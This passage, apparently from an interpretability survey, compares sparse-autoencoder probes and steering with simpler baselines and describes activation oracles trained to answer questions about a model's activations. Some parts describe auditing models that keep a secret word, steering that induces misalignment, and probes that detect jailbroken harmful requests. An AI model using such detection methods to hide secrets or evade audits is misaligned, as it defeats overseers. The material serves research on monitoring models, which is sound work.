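Hallucination is an example of the last problem. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and that familiar names suppress them. To explain a confident false answer, an investigator has to find out why these latents were inactive, but the graph shows only active latents.

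Most of these errors lead to false predictions about what happens when someone changes the model's activations. Researchers can test such predictions by removing a latent (ablation) to see whether the behaviour depended on it, or by adding one (steering) to see whether it can produce the behaviour. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6. The paths for the last digit collapsed, those for the rough size of the sum remained, and the model answered 98. This fits the graph well, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, which fits less well because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

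In broader checks, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. The individual case studies are weaker evidence, because the team usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

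A latent can matter even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose two latents each add 8 to a word's logit, which would otherwise be −2. Removing either one leaves the logit at 6 and the word's probability at 0.998. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.12. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Arora and colleagues therefore also measure completeness by removing the whole circuit at once.

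Steering has the opposite weakness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing showed that adding the "provocative" latent to a well-behaved model can cause misalignment, but other latents might do the same. Subtracting a latent from the misbehaving model comes closer to answering the original question. In both cases, the effect has to be larger than that of random latents added or subtracted at the same strength, because any large enough change to the activations will change what a model writes.

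An investigator could combine these tests on the "smile" model. If latent 9936 carries the secret word, removing it should make the hints unrelated to smiling, while the model still plays the game in fluent English. Adding it to another Taboo model, whose word is "dance", should make that model's hints relate more to smiling. If removing the latent made the replies incoherent, that would show only that the intervention had damaged the model.

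## Testing whether the latents are worth having

Removing latent 9936 from the "smile" model can show that the latent carries the secret word, but not that finding it required an SAE. A probe or the logit lens might give the same answer with far less compute. From early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. Others asked whether SAE training finds anything that a partly random dictionary would lack.

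### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They might still be better inputs for a probe when training data are scarce or misleading. For example, a probe that uses a single latent for living rooms has fewer ways to go wrong than one that can weight thousands of raw activation values.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the two classes,

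$$s_i = \big|\, \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{no}} \,\big| ,$$

kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Five baselines used the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baselines on a given test set by luck. To guard against this, the team used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on separate test data. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered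 the average test score.

SAE probes did no better under harder conditions. The team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these settings, although the procedure chose them on as many as 40 tasks. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

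Labels offered a small advantage. For three of the eight tasks, the team had a language model rank a probe's eight latents by relevance. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", the model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the changed prompts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians, the probe needed all eight latents.

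SAEs also seemed promising at first for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on one task of practical importance. They trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) disguises the request. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with other jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

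An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE helped clean the data. Sparse probes quickly exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as endings in brackets, that any probe could have used to tell them apart. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may also have helped the linear probes.

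This and other negative results, including AxBench (described below) and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs, led the team to deprioritise research on improving SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging, but argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that sparse probing does not test what SAEs are supposed to do. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into readable concepts might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the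 right concepts.

Marks's objection is reasonable about the sparse probes. However, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of latents, and these also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the SAE itself loses information about harmful intent in its reconstruction error.

Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect the researchers' concept of harm. The target model's concept may be slightly different, and an SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would score lower because of the difference. The commenter suggested having the probes predict whether the model will refuse, which would be closer to explaining its behaviour.

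### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well methods detect a concept and steer with it. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Google's SAEs, so every concept had a latent labeled as representing it. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the training set had 72 texts that expressed it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. The detection test also included texts that used related words in a different sense.

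The simplest competitor, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The projection of a new activation onto $w$ detects the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ steers towards it.

For steering, a language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

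$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} ,$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
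| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's weakness in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a latent that tracked the concept. However, a classifier that counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. These concepts tended to concern particular words, and the SAE added almost nothing to what could be learned from the text alone.

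Choosing the latent with examples did not improve steering. The linear probe was also excellent at detection but poor at steering. A direction can separate two groups of activations well without being the one that changes the model's output.

### Choosing latents that steer well

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that better labels might improve the SAE's results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this in *Steering LLMs?*, using human-written labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They then looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others.

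To rank the pairs of latents and tags, they used a version of the F1 score that does not depend on how common a tag is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + \frac{1 - \pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}$$

TPR is the share of posts with the tag that the latent detects, FNR is the share it misses, and FPR is the share of other posts it wrongly marks. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which gives FPR 999 times the weight of FNR. A latent that detects half of the tagged posts scores 0.67 if it marks no other posts, but 0.40 if it marks one in a thousand of them. They also required some evidence that the latent affects the output, and kept the best 50 pairs.

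On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before, which supports the claim that selecting latents improved the results. Dropping the check on the latent's output had little effect.

The SAE and LoRA scores are not directly comparable, because LoRA was tested on the original AxBench concepts and the SAE on Stack Exchange topics. Those topics were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier topics alone would not explain why the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score. But they chose their latents from a dictionary of about 131,000, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts. They have shown that some SAE latents steer well and that people can find them with labelled data, though the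 typical latent may still steer badly.

This doesn't make SAEs a good way to control a model, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "*controlled* damage". Prompting works better for control, but that matters less for explanation. A prompt can make a model talk about baseball without showing which direction in its activations represents baseball.

### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares an SAE with a second dictionary built with knowledge of the right concepts. If that dictionary works and the SAE doesn't, the problem is the SAE rather than the idea that concepts are directions. A comparison with prompting can't show which of the two is responsible for a poor result.

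Their case study was a task that earlier researchers had already traced in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name to produce, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The supervised dictionary has one direction for every value of every attribute, calculated as a difference of averages:

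$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{average}(a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}) - \text{average}(a)$$

Here $a$ is the output of one of the model's attention heads. The overall average plus the three relevant directions should approximately equal $a$. To edit the answer, the researcher subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds the direction for another name.

Makelov and colleagues tested both kinds of dictionary in three ways. The first test replaces the heads' outputs with their reconstructions and measures how much the model still prefers the right name. It also measures how much of that preference the model loses when only the reconstruction error remains. The second edits one attribute and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The third checks whether the latents' descriptions predict the effects of changing them.

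SAEs did better here than in the other comparisons. Those trained on general text and those trained on the task's prompts both contained readable latents for the task. Some of the task-trained SAEs, using the newer Gated and TopK designs, allowed edits about as effective as the supervised dictionary's. But an investigator facing unexplained behaviour has neither a large set of prompts that isolate it nor a list of the attributes involved. The method is most useful for checking an SAE on a behaviour researchers already understand, before they apply the SAE to one they don't.

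### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that could not learn properly. They first used artificial data in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 present at a time. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right L0.

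When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the BatchTopK dictionary. TopK found 99.9 percent of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones.

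These data are harder than real activations in one respect because more features are active relative to the number of dimensions. Here 20 features are active in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20 percent. An SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B has 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or about 7 percent. The exact recovery rates may not carry over to real activations, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions.

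For real activations, the team used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and trained SAEs with 73,728 latents in the normal way. They then trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
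- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Fully trained | Closest handicapped version | Frozen decoder or encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 or 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | With a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 |
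| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.001 to 0.07 below fully trained |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | About 0.6 |

The last measure, from a benchmark called RAVEL, takes latent strengths from the token "Tokyo" and inserts them at the token "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which latents to transfer. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, the mask can combine even poor directions into a useful edit.

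The probe result has a similar explanation. In a very large dictionary, some latent will match almost any common distinction by chance. At an L0 of 225, the best single latent was right 70 percent of the time in the trained SAE and 65 percent of the time in the SAE with a frozen encoder. Guessing gives 50 percent, so three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing did not depend on learning what the latents respond to.

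### What a matching baseline shows

Suppose someone presents a label score of 0.9 as evidence that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. How much this should raise their confidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{score of } 0.9 \mid \text{the SAE learned the concepts})}{P(\text{score of } 0.9 \mid \text{it did not})} .$$

If a dictionary that did not learn the concepts usually scores 0.9 too, the ratio is close to one and the score is hardly evidence that the trained SAE learned them. The trained SAE may still be better in some way that the metric doesn't measure, just as two students of different ability can get the same mark on an easy exam. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

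There is also reason to doubt that the soft-frozen SAE failed to learn the concepts. A direction of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so it can give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 to a real concept. If the starting directions are uniformly random, a typical one has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given concept in 2,304 dimensions, and even the best of 73,728 reaches only around 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore be a real concept with a lot of noise added. This would explain why it scores so much better than a fully frozen one on reconstruction and editing.

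The fully frozen versions are cleaner tests, and they do worse on both of those measures. They still come close to the trained ones on single-latent probing, so that score in particular is a poor measure of whether training found anything.

Researchers can also randomise the target model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer with random weights still passes on information about the tokens it reads, so a latent for a word or a type of text can appear in a model that has learned nothing. A readable latent is evidence about the model's learned computation only if a random model would not have produced a similar one.

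### Different latents from different seeds

If an SAE recovered the model's own units, retraining it from a different random seed should give roughly the same dictionary. Braun and colleagues found similar latents across seeds for ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a later paper by Paulo and Belrose, suggests that this stability can't be assumed.

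A small example shows how two dictionaries can be equally good. Suppose every activation is the sum of one colour, red ($r$) or blue ($b$), and one shape, triangle ($t$) or square ($s$). Four latents with these directions rebuild every activation perfectly, two at a time. But for any vector $c$, so do latents with the directions

$$r + c, \quad b + c, \quad t - c, \quad s - c ,$$

because $(r + c) + (t - c) = r + t$. The error and the L0 are the same for every $c$, so the random start may decide which version training finds.

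In this example, the "red" latent is active on exactly the red inputs in every version, so its label would always be correct. But steering with it adds $r + c$, which may do something quite different from adding $r$. This is one way for a latent to detect a concept perfectly and still steer badly, as many did in AxBench.

If a latent appears again when the autoencoder is trained with a second random seed, it is less likely to be an accident of initialization. This doesn't show that the model uses the latent, because the training objective can lead to the same distortion in every run. For example, each run could produce a general "female" latent that fails to activate on "Lily".

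### The case for discovery

All the comparisons so far start with a concept the researchers chose. Supporters of SAEs reply that this misses the main purpose of SAEs, which is to suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal that a model is also tracking something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concept to be specified beforehand. In the exchange with Marks, even the DeepMind researcher who defended the negative results thought most of the interesting uses of SAEs were in discovering things and generating hypotheses.

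Marks attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where researchers know about an unwanted mechanism but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reduced this reliance without any examples labelled by gender, by reading the labels of the latents involved and removing the latents related to gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

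The discovery defence lowers the standard an SAE has to meet. If researchers use a latent only to suggest a hypothesis, it can be distorted, or one of several equally good versions, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis another way. On this view, an SAE is an elaborate form of clustering, and Marks and others in the discussion were content to treat it as one.

But this defence means that SAEs must be compared with every other source of hypotheses. One participant doubted whether they are better than methods that need only the model's text and no expensive training beforehand. The tests in this section can't settle that, because none of them gave researchers a model with an unknown problem and measured how quickly they found it with and without an SAE. The closest evidence comes from debugging datasets. Smith and colleagues quickly found the formatting differences with an SAE, but Kantamneni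 and colleagues found similar problems with ordinary probes.

### Baselines to run

The right baseline depends on what someone claims for the SAE:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A latent detects a concept | Difference in means and logistic regression on the raw activations, and word counts on the text |
| A latent steers the model | A prompt, a difference-in-means vector, and random directions of the same strength |
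| The latents are readable | The same labelling and scoring for SAEs with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder |
| The latents reflect what the model learned | The same SAE training on a copy of the model with random weights |
| A particular latent is one of the model's own units | SAEs trained from other random seeds |
| The SAE revealed something unexpected | The same time and compute spent on reading transcripts, clustering and probes |

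The baseline has to go through the same selection as the SAE. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the "provocative" latent by ranking all latents by attribution and steering with the top 100. A single random direction would be too weak a comparison, because it wasn't selected from many candidates. A fairer test would repeat the whole procedure on an SAE with a frozen decoder and measure how strongly its best latent changes the model's behaviour. A similar effect would mean that the selection procedure accounts for most of the result, while a much smaller one would be good evidence that the trained dictionary had found a direction that matters.

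## Training a model to answer questions about activations

An SAE splits an activation into latents, which a language model then usually labels. Researchers can also skip the SAE and give the activation directly to a language model to interpret. Models can do this to a small extent without any training, because they already work with such vectors internally.

### Patching an activation into another prompt

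Patching an activation means copying it from one run of a model into another. Researchers had mainly done this to find which activations an output depends on. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used it to get descriptions of activations. They save an activation from the target model and write a second prompt that ends in a placeholder such as "x". While a model processes this prompt, they replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

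If the prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, the model continues it by describing whatever the activation represents. In one test, Vicuna 13B was given activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". It described a country in the United Kingdom when the activation came from layer 1 or 2, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales when it came from layer 5, and Diana herself when it came from layer 6. The logit lens shows little at such early layers.

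The team also found that patching was significantly more accurate than trained probes on six of 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive from the activation at the company's name, patching was right 48 percent of the time and the probe was right 5 percent of the time.

The comparison favours patching in two ways. First, patching had many attempts, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared for any choice of layer at which to insert the activation. Second, a probe can only give answers that occur in its training data, so it has almost no chance of naming a company's chief executive when most companies have different ones.

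A correct answer also doesn't show that the activation contained that answer. The activation only has to identify the company, because the model can recall the executive's name in the layers after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They ask Llama 2 70B Chat to summarise a message, put five placeholders where the message should be, and insert the activation at all five. Once the model has named something, it tends to continue with whatever else it knows about it. An activation for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To find the words that come from the activation $h$, they score each word $t_i$ by how much the activation raises its probability, given the words before it:

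$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.7 with the activation and 0.1 without it, its score is the difference, 0.6. If "tourist" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, its score is only 0.02, so it probably follows from the earlier words. The activation may still contain the information when the score is low, because the earlier words may have already made the word easy to guess.

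Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of a text-based game world, where the model had to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

However, patching without training is fragile. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to recover a document's topic from its averaged activations in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that began like a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs still collapsed into repetition. A likely reason is that the model never received such vectors in such positions during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on this kind of input.

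### LatentQA: questions with known answers

Fine-tuning a model to describe activations requires correct descriptions to train on, but nobody can write one by looking at an activation. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets around this by putting known information into the activations. The researchers place an instruction, called a control, before an ordinary user message. For example, the control might tell the target model to talk like a pirate. The target model processes both, and the researchers save its activations on the user message. Attention can carry traces of the control into these activations.

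A GPT model that can read the control then writes questions and answers about it, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Finally, Pan and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target model, the decoder, to give the right answers when it has the activations but not the control. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{activations}) .$$

The abstract of *LatentQA* calls these data "pseudo-labeled". Each answer describes the instruction given to the target model, not the resulting activation. If the target model doesn't follow the instruction and replies in plain English, the training answer is still "like a pirate". The decoder therefore learns to report any trace of the instruction it can find in the activation, whether or not the target model follows it.

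*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports that its team could not reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint. The approach does not seem to depend on that code, since Karvonen and colleagues trained their own working decoders on the same questions and answers.

### The activation oracle, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues wanted an explainer that could answer any question, so they trained it on more varied data. A single training step for their activation oracle goes as follows:

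1. The target model reads a text, for example a film review. The researchers take its activations on one token or several consecutive tokens, from a layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The placeholder is simply a question mark.
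3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. They adjust the oracle's weights so that the right answer becomes more likely.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter switched off, the same network serves as the target model, so the team can compute activations as needed instead of storing them.

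In step 3, let $v$ be the target model's activation and $h$ the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The team uses the steering formula with $\alpha = 1$:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|} .$$

Suppose $h$ has length 10 and $v = (3, 4)$. Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The researchers multiply this by 10 and add the result, $(6, 8)$, which has the same length as $h$. If $v$ were $(30, 40)$, they would add the same vector, so the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

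This norm-matching gives every input a suitable size, whatever layer it comes from. The oracle can also take other kinds of vectors, such as an SAE latent's direction or the difference between two models' activations. Anthropic suggests using oracles to interpret the part of an activation that an SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activation about to be overwritten grew during training to 20 times its original length when they injected after the first layer, and to 100,000 times when they injected after the second. This happened with the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They don't explain the growth. It is possibly because overwriting discards this activation, so its size hardly affects the loss and training doesn't limit it, whereas adding keeps it in the oracle's input.

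Overwriting can still work, as in the team's oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, which replaces the activation at the first layer with a vector scaled to a fixed length. That version also trains all the model's weights and uses only one middle layer, so its results can't be compared directly with the others.

### The training data

The oracle's training set has about one million examples of three kinds:

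| Data | Examples | Typical question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that has read the system prompt |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | The label in an existing dataset |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | What were the previous 10 tokens? | The text itself |

The classification examples come from seven datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and the truth of simple statements. Two thirds of the examples give the oracle a single activation, because with activations for the whole text it could often solve the task by text inversion, recovering the text and then judging that. The team also varies which token near the end supplies the activation, because always using the same position made the oracle generalise poorly.

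Context prediction uses equal amounts of web text and chat. The oracle has to predict the tokens just before or just after those whose activations it receives. (The paper gives the maximum number as 20 in one place and 50 in another.)

Training takes little compute compared with training a language model. It took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama-3.3-70B, it took a total of 90 GPU-hours across four H200s.

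None of the correct answers used in training are about the target model's own computation. For "The city of Paris is in Italy", the correct answer to "Is this statement true?" is "no", whether or not the target model represents the statement as false. The training therefore does nothing to stop an oracle from drawing its own conclusions. The oracle is also never trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues found that it often gives wrong answers and usually answers even when its confidence is low.

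### What more data adds

The team trained oracles on the system-prompt data alone, then added classification, then context prediction, to see whether each dataset helps. They tested these oracles and the untrained model on tasks unlike the training data, such as finding the Taboo model's secret word. The full mixture did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two.

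The gains from adding training datasets varied a lot. On Gemma 2 9B, system-prompt data alone gave competitive results on secret-keeping tasks, but on Qwen3-8B it did poorly at the Taboo task and the other datasets made a large difference. In another test, the target models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle had to name those facts using only activations from the person's name. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with all the data. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but adding datasets made no clear difference to its accuracy.

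More data also made training more reliable. With system-prompt data alone, the Gemma oracle identified a user's gender 91 percent of the time at the best learning rate, but only 65 percent at the next best. With the full mixture, results were stable across most learning rates.

Adding datasets makes the training set both larger and more varied. To separate the two effects, the team trained Qwen3-8B twice on 400,000 examples, once with context prediction in the mixture and once without it. The model trained with context prediction did better on most tests, although it saw far fewer direct questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved results further. This is good evidence that context prediction and more data both help, but weaker evidence that variety helps in general, because the team tested only one added task, on one model, and did not tune the proportions of the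 mixture.

Training data built from SAE latents was not worth including. The team trained SAEs at three depths of Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5 mini describe 20,000 latents from each. They kept the descriptions that scored above 80 percent on detection, about 45,000 in all, and turned each into four yes-or-no questions. For a latent that responds to sports stadiums, the questions might be whether it relates to sports, to stadiums, to libraries and to hospitals. In a separate task, the oracle had to produce the five passages that activated a latent most strongly.

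Training on these data made the oracle much better at describing latents, though still no better than GPT-5 mini. It helped a little on some classification tasks but hardly at all on the audits, where it sometimes made results slightly worse. Skill at describing single latents therefore does not seem to carry over easily to questions about whole activations. Since the descriptions alone had cost about $1,000, Karvonen and colleagues left SAE data out of the final mixture.

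### Training on the results of experiments

Researchers can also train an explainer on facts about the target model itself, after establishing those facts by experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of question, with a separate explainer for each.

**Latent descriptions.** The explainer receives the direction of an SAE latent in place of a word and must describe what activates the latent. The correct answers are Neuronpedia's labels for latents of Llama-3.1-8B.

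In the activation patching task, the target model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a short list of answers. The researchers then replace its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the original sentence, the inserted activations and their location, and has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.

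In **input ablation**, the target model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer sees the question and the hint, but no activations, and has to predict what the model would answer without the hint.

For the last two tasks, the researchers selected examples so that the output changed in about half of them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer was right both about whether the output changes and about what it becomes:

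| Task | Target model | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training clearly makes a large difference. Before it, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time.

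For latent descriptions, a judge model compared each prediction with the Neuronpedia label and scored the match from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in the training data. Whole activations have no labels, so Li and colleagues scored those explanations by simulation and multiplied the scores by 100.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | New latents | Whole activations |
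|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with vectors converted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training on latents helped much less with whole activations. The untrained model scored 43.3 and the trained model 49.7, while Qwen3-8B scored well below both even after training. The untrained model had an advantage, because its score uses the best of five explanations, each made with the inserted vector at a different strength.

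The scores on new latents may be too low, however. Li and colleagues examined 100 predictions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed only about 27 percent to the explainer's own mistakes and 43.5 percent to poor Neuronpedia labels. One label mentioned technical terms about computation, but the latent was active on phrases like "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons or contrasts.

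### Whether a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained for the same job. On patching and input ablation, the copy of the target model was the more accurate explainer whichever of the two models was the target. This rules out the explanation that Qwen3-8B is simply better at explaining.

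There is less reason to think that the copy does better because it examines its own mechanisms. In the hint task, a copy can give the answer it would produce without the hint, and this will often be right because its weights are nearly the same as the target model's. This makes the copy useful for predicting the target model's behaviour, but it can make these predictions without any information about how the target model uses the hint.

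Something similar may happen with patching. When Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to explain Qwen without the inserted activation, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama reached with the activation. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama copy without the activation also beat Qwen with it, by 45.2 to 41.7. So most of the copy's advantage on this task cannot come from reading the inserted activation better. It may come from processing the sentence in the same way as the target model.

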